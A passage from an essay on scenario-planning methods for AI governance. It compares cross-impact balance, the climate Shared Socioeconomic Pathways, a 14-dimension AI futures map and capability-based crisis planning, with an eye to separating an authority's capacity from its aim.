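Because the method adds up influences one at a time, it can't easily represent companies that support a regulator's budget only while its rules suit them. Unstable combinations can also last for years. American limits on supercomputer exports stayed in force even as they became steadily less useful, so a team writing about 2030 shouldn't drop a misaimed regime just because it might correct itself by 2040.

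The scoring is also laborious. Seven two-state factors need 168 scores, twice the number of pairs in the morphological check, because capacity's effect on aim is scored separately from aim's effect on capacity. In *Constructing Consistent Energy Scenarios using Cross Impact Matrices*, Broll and Blumberg reduce the work by narrowing many possible drivers to a few external ones, and arrive at four consistent energy scenarios up to 2050.

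### The climate pathways

Climate researchers already describe something close to capacity and aim separately in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), the five paths for society that van Vuuren and colleagues cross with levels of warming. *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) summarises the pathways in tables with separate rows for "institutions" and "policy orientation". The last column of the table below shows how hard each pathway makes it to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change.

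| Pathway | Institutions | Policy orientation | Difficulty of cutting emissions / adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Effective nationally and internationally | Sustainable development | Low / low |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Uneven, modestly effective | Weak focus on sustainability | Medium / medium |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Weak globally; national governments dominate | Security | High / high |
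| SSP4, Inequality | Effective for the political and business elite, not for others | Benefit of that elite | Low / high |
| SSP5, Fossil-fueled development | Increasingly effective, geared to competitive markets | Development, free markets, human capital | High / low |

SSP1 and SSP5 both have effective institutions, but cutting emissions is easy in SSP1 and hard in SSP5. This is partly because their policy orientations differ, and partly because SSP5 has abundant fossil fuels and very high energy demand.

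SSP4 is a capable but misaimed regime if the reference harm is climate damage to poor people. Its international elite can act quickly and decisively, which helps make emissions easier to cut. But much of the population has little access to institutions that could help it cope with floods or failed harvests. The same institutions would look much better aimed if the reference harm were emissions.

The two rows partly overlap. The institutions entry for SSP4 includes whom the institutions serve, and the entry for SSP5 includes what they promote. In SSP3, global institutions are weak, but some regions move towards authoritarian governments that regulate their economies heavily. A team that copied this layout for AI scenarios would need to state whose capacity each entry describes and move every purpose from the institutions row to the other row.

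How O'Neill and colleagues arrived at SSP4 may be more useful than the table. They started from outcomes, how hard it would be to adapt to climate change and how hard to cut emissions, and then looked for societies that would produce each combination. They therefore had to explain how adapting could be hard while cutting emissions was easy. Their answer was a world of extreme inequality, which they found less well represented in earlier scenarios. They also suspect that the recurring themes in those scenarios may partly reflect "lock-in" to one way of framing the subject.

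An AI team can do the same by requiring a story in which the authority is capable and the reference harm is frequent, then asking experts to work backwards to an explanation. The experts have to find a way to make that combination plausible, whereas in a consistency check they could rule it out because they doubted it.

*Narrative and quantitative analysis of democratic principles in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* finds that even these pathways' storylines rarely centre on participation, accountability or justice, which are all parts of aim. Anyone who wants to explore how the majority in SSP4 might change whom its institutions serve would need to add that to the storyline.

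### How the projections returned to one index

Policy orientation disappeared when the pathways' narratives were turned into numbers for use in models. *Governance in socio-economic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (Andrijevic, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, 2020) projects governance for each country. Its overview of the pathways has one row for governance and none for policy orientation. Its governance index averages the six Worldwide Governance Indicators, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

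They used data on 173 countries from 1995 to 2015 to estimate how this index varies with income per person, higher education and the gap in schooling between men and women. They then applied these estimates to existing projections of the three factors up to 2100, assuming that countries would converge at different speeds depending on the pathway. In SSP3, 30% of the world's population still lives under weak governance in 2050, while in SSP1 weak governance has almost disappeared by then.

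The projections for SSP1 and SSP5 are very similar, which Andrijevic and colleagues attribute to the almost identical descriptions of governance in the original narratives. Their explanation is fair for institutional effectiveness, but the narratives describe quite different policy orientations.

SSP4 falls between SSP2 and SSP3. A national average can't distinguish institutions that work well for an elite and badly for everyone else from institutions that are mediocre for all. Two of the figures leave out SSP4 and SSP5, the pathways in which effective institutions serve narrow or environmentally damaging ends, because their results are similar to those of other pathways.

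The projections leave out policy orientation rather than combining it with effectiveness. But the index includes some aims, because the World Bank's indicators cover democratic accountability and "sound" policies as well as the ability to carry out policies.

The single index does little harm when Andrijevic and colleagues use it to ask how well countries could adapt to climate change. Adapting is fairly easy in both SSP1 and SSP5, so they can reasonably score alike. Using the same index to judge whether countries will cut emissions would be a mistake, because it would treat a society that wants to give up fossil fuels like one that relies on them. IIASA, an Austrian research institute that publishes extensions to the pathways, points to research in which governance is the main obstacle to cutting emissions. An index of this kind can help show whether a country is able to cut emissions, but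 not whether it wants to.

Andrijevic and colleagues also project government effectiveness separately, which is closer to capacity than the average. A modeller could combine that projection with the policy orientations in O'Neill and colleagues' table. This would recover much of the distinction between capacity and aim for SSP1 and SSP5, but not for SSP4, where the difference lies within countries.

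### A map with fourteen dimensions

Adding dimensions doesn't necessarily separate governance capacity from governance aim. Kilian's survey worksheet *AI Alternative Futures* divides the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, each with three or four possible conditions, which allows about 15.1 million combinations. The dimensions include how general AI becomes, how fast it improves, who develops it and which risk is most dangerous.

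International governance is one of the 14, and its conditions are "weak", "capable" and "good". Weak governance means that competition or conflict reduces collective action. Capable governance means a modest increase in norms and safety agreements, and good governance means widespread norms, an international safety regime and stronger institutions. "Capable" is thus halfway between "weak" and "good", and the worksheet has no option for a regime that is fully capable but not good.

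People also use the worksheet to rate, one condition at a time, how plausible each condition is and how it would affect stability, technical safety or international security. Someone who reads "good governance" will very likely answer that it improves security, and that assumption will then appear in the map as expert opinion.

Replacing the three conditions with two-ended rows for capacity and aim would be a small change relative to the size of the map. It would raise the number of combinations to about 20.2 million. Nobody could read all the scenarios in either version, so the map is mainly useful for selecting scenarios. Checking the original version for consistency would require judging 981 pairs, which would take about 16 hours at a minute each.

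### From scenarios to what a government must be able to do

Some planners use scenarios to decide which abilities a government needs, and don't expect anyone to remember them afterwards. Defence and homeland security planners call this *capability-based planning*. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applies it to four threats: loss of control over AI, concentrated power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

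In one method, a team chooses three axes for each threat in advance, each with two ends, and looks for scenarios at all eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Choosing the axes first makes the team's bias easier to see. Of 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used, 12 were about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also skewed toward terrorism.

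The library contains 28 scenarios and 65 government capabilities. Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters first ask whether the capability meets a need in the scenario, whether a government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects.

The first question tests aim, so the method gives no credit for a general reputation for strength. Calder's regulator may be excellent at checking labels, but checking labels meets no need in a scenario where attackers shut down a power station. Label checking therefore fails the first question, however many inspectors do it.

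Mengesha and colleagues have tried this on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and they treat the results as tentative. All but one of the 13 mostly needed preparation before the crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule. One exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis outright, where containing deployed models ranked first. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail.

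The method assumes a generally competent government and covers what a crisis demands of it. It does not cover what a particular government has or would choose to do, and it leaves the audit of real governments for later. A government that can contain a dangerous model may still decide to keep it running, as the committee in *AI 2027* did. The raters could therefore also judge whether the authority would use the capability on this target under its present orders, answering separately for each of Calder's regulators.

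### Choosing a method for readers who remember four stories

The methods differ most in how much labour they require and what readers learn from them. The labour figures below count single judgments by one person.

| Method | Number of scenarios | Labour | What outsiders can check | What readers remember |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two grid | 4 | An afternoon | The axes and their anchors | Four stories |
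| Morphological analysis with seven two-ended axes | 128, cut to about 5 | 84 pairs, then a vote | Every deletion, if the team publishes its reasons | About five stories |
| Cross-impact balance with the same axes | 128, cut to the self-consistent ones | 168 scores | Every score, and what happens if it changes | A few stories, and why each would last |
| Shared Socioeconomic Pathways | 5 | Several expert meetings and 38 pages of reviewers' comments | Tables of assumptions | Five contrasting worlds |
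| Kilian's map | About 15.1 million | 92 ratings, or 981 pairs for a full check | The list of conditions and the ratings | No story until somebody selects one |
| Capability-based planning | 28 | 1,820 pairings of capability and scenario, each with up to five ratings | The axes, ratings and decision rule | A list of things to prepare |

For most teams writing about AI, morphological analysis with published reasons probably gives the most benefit for the effort. If the experts need a minute for each pair, it takes less than two hours longer than the grid, plus the time they spend arguing about difficult pairs. Cross-impact balance is worth the additional scoring when the team mainly disagrees about whether capable authorities correct their own aim. Capability-based planning suits a government that already has its stories and must decide what to build. The government still needs the stories,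 because ministers will remember them more easily than a matrix with 1,820 cells.

This work helps readers of the finished set only if the selected stories preserve the distinction between capacity and aim. A team that can publish four stories should include two with equally capable authorities and different aims, and give both the same AI progress, access to models and degree of cooperation between countries. Readers can then attribute the difference in harm to aim. The safety axis must be free to differ between the two stories because it records the harm. However, two of the four stories then share one technological future, so the set covers less of the uncertainty about AI itself.
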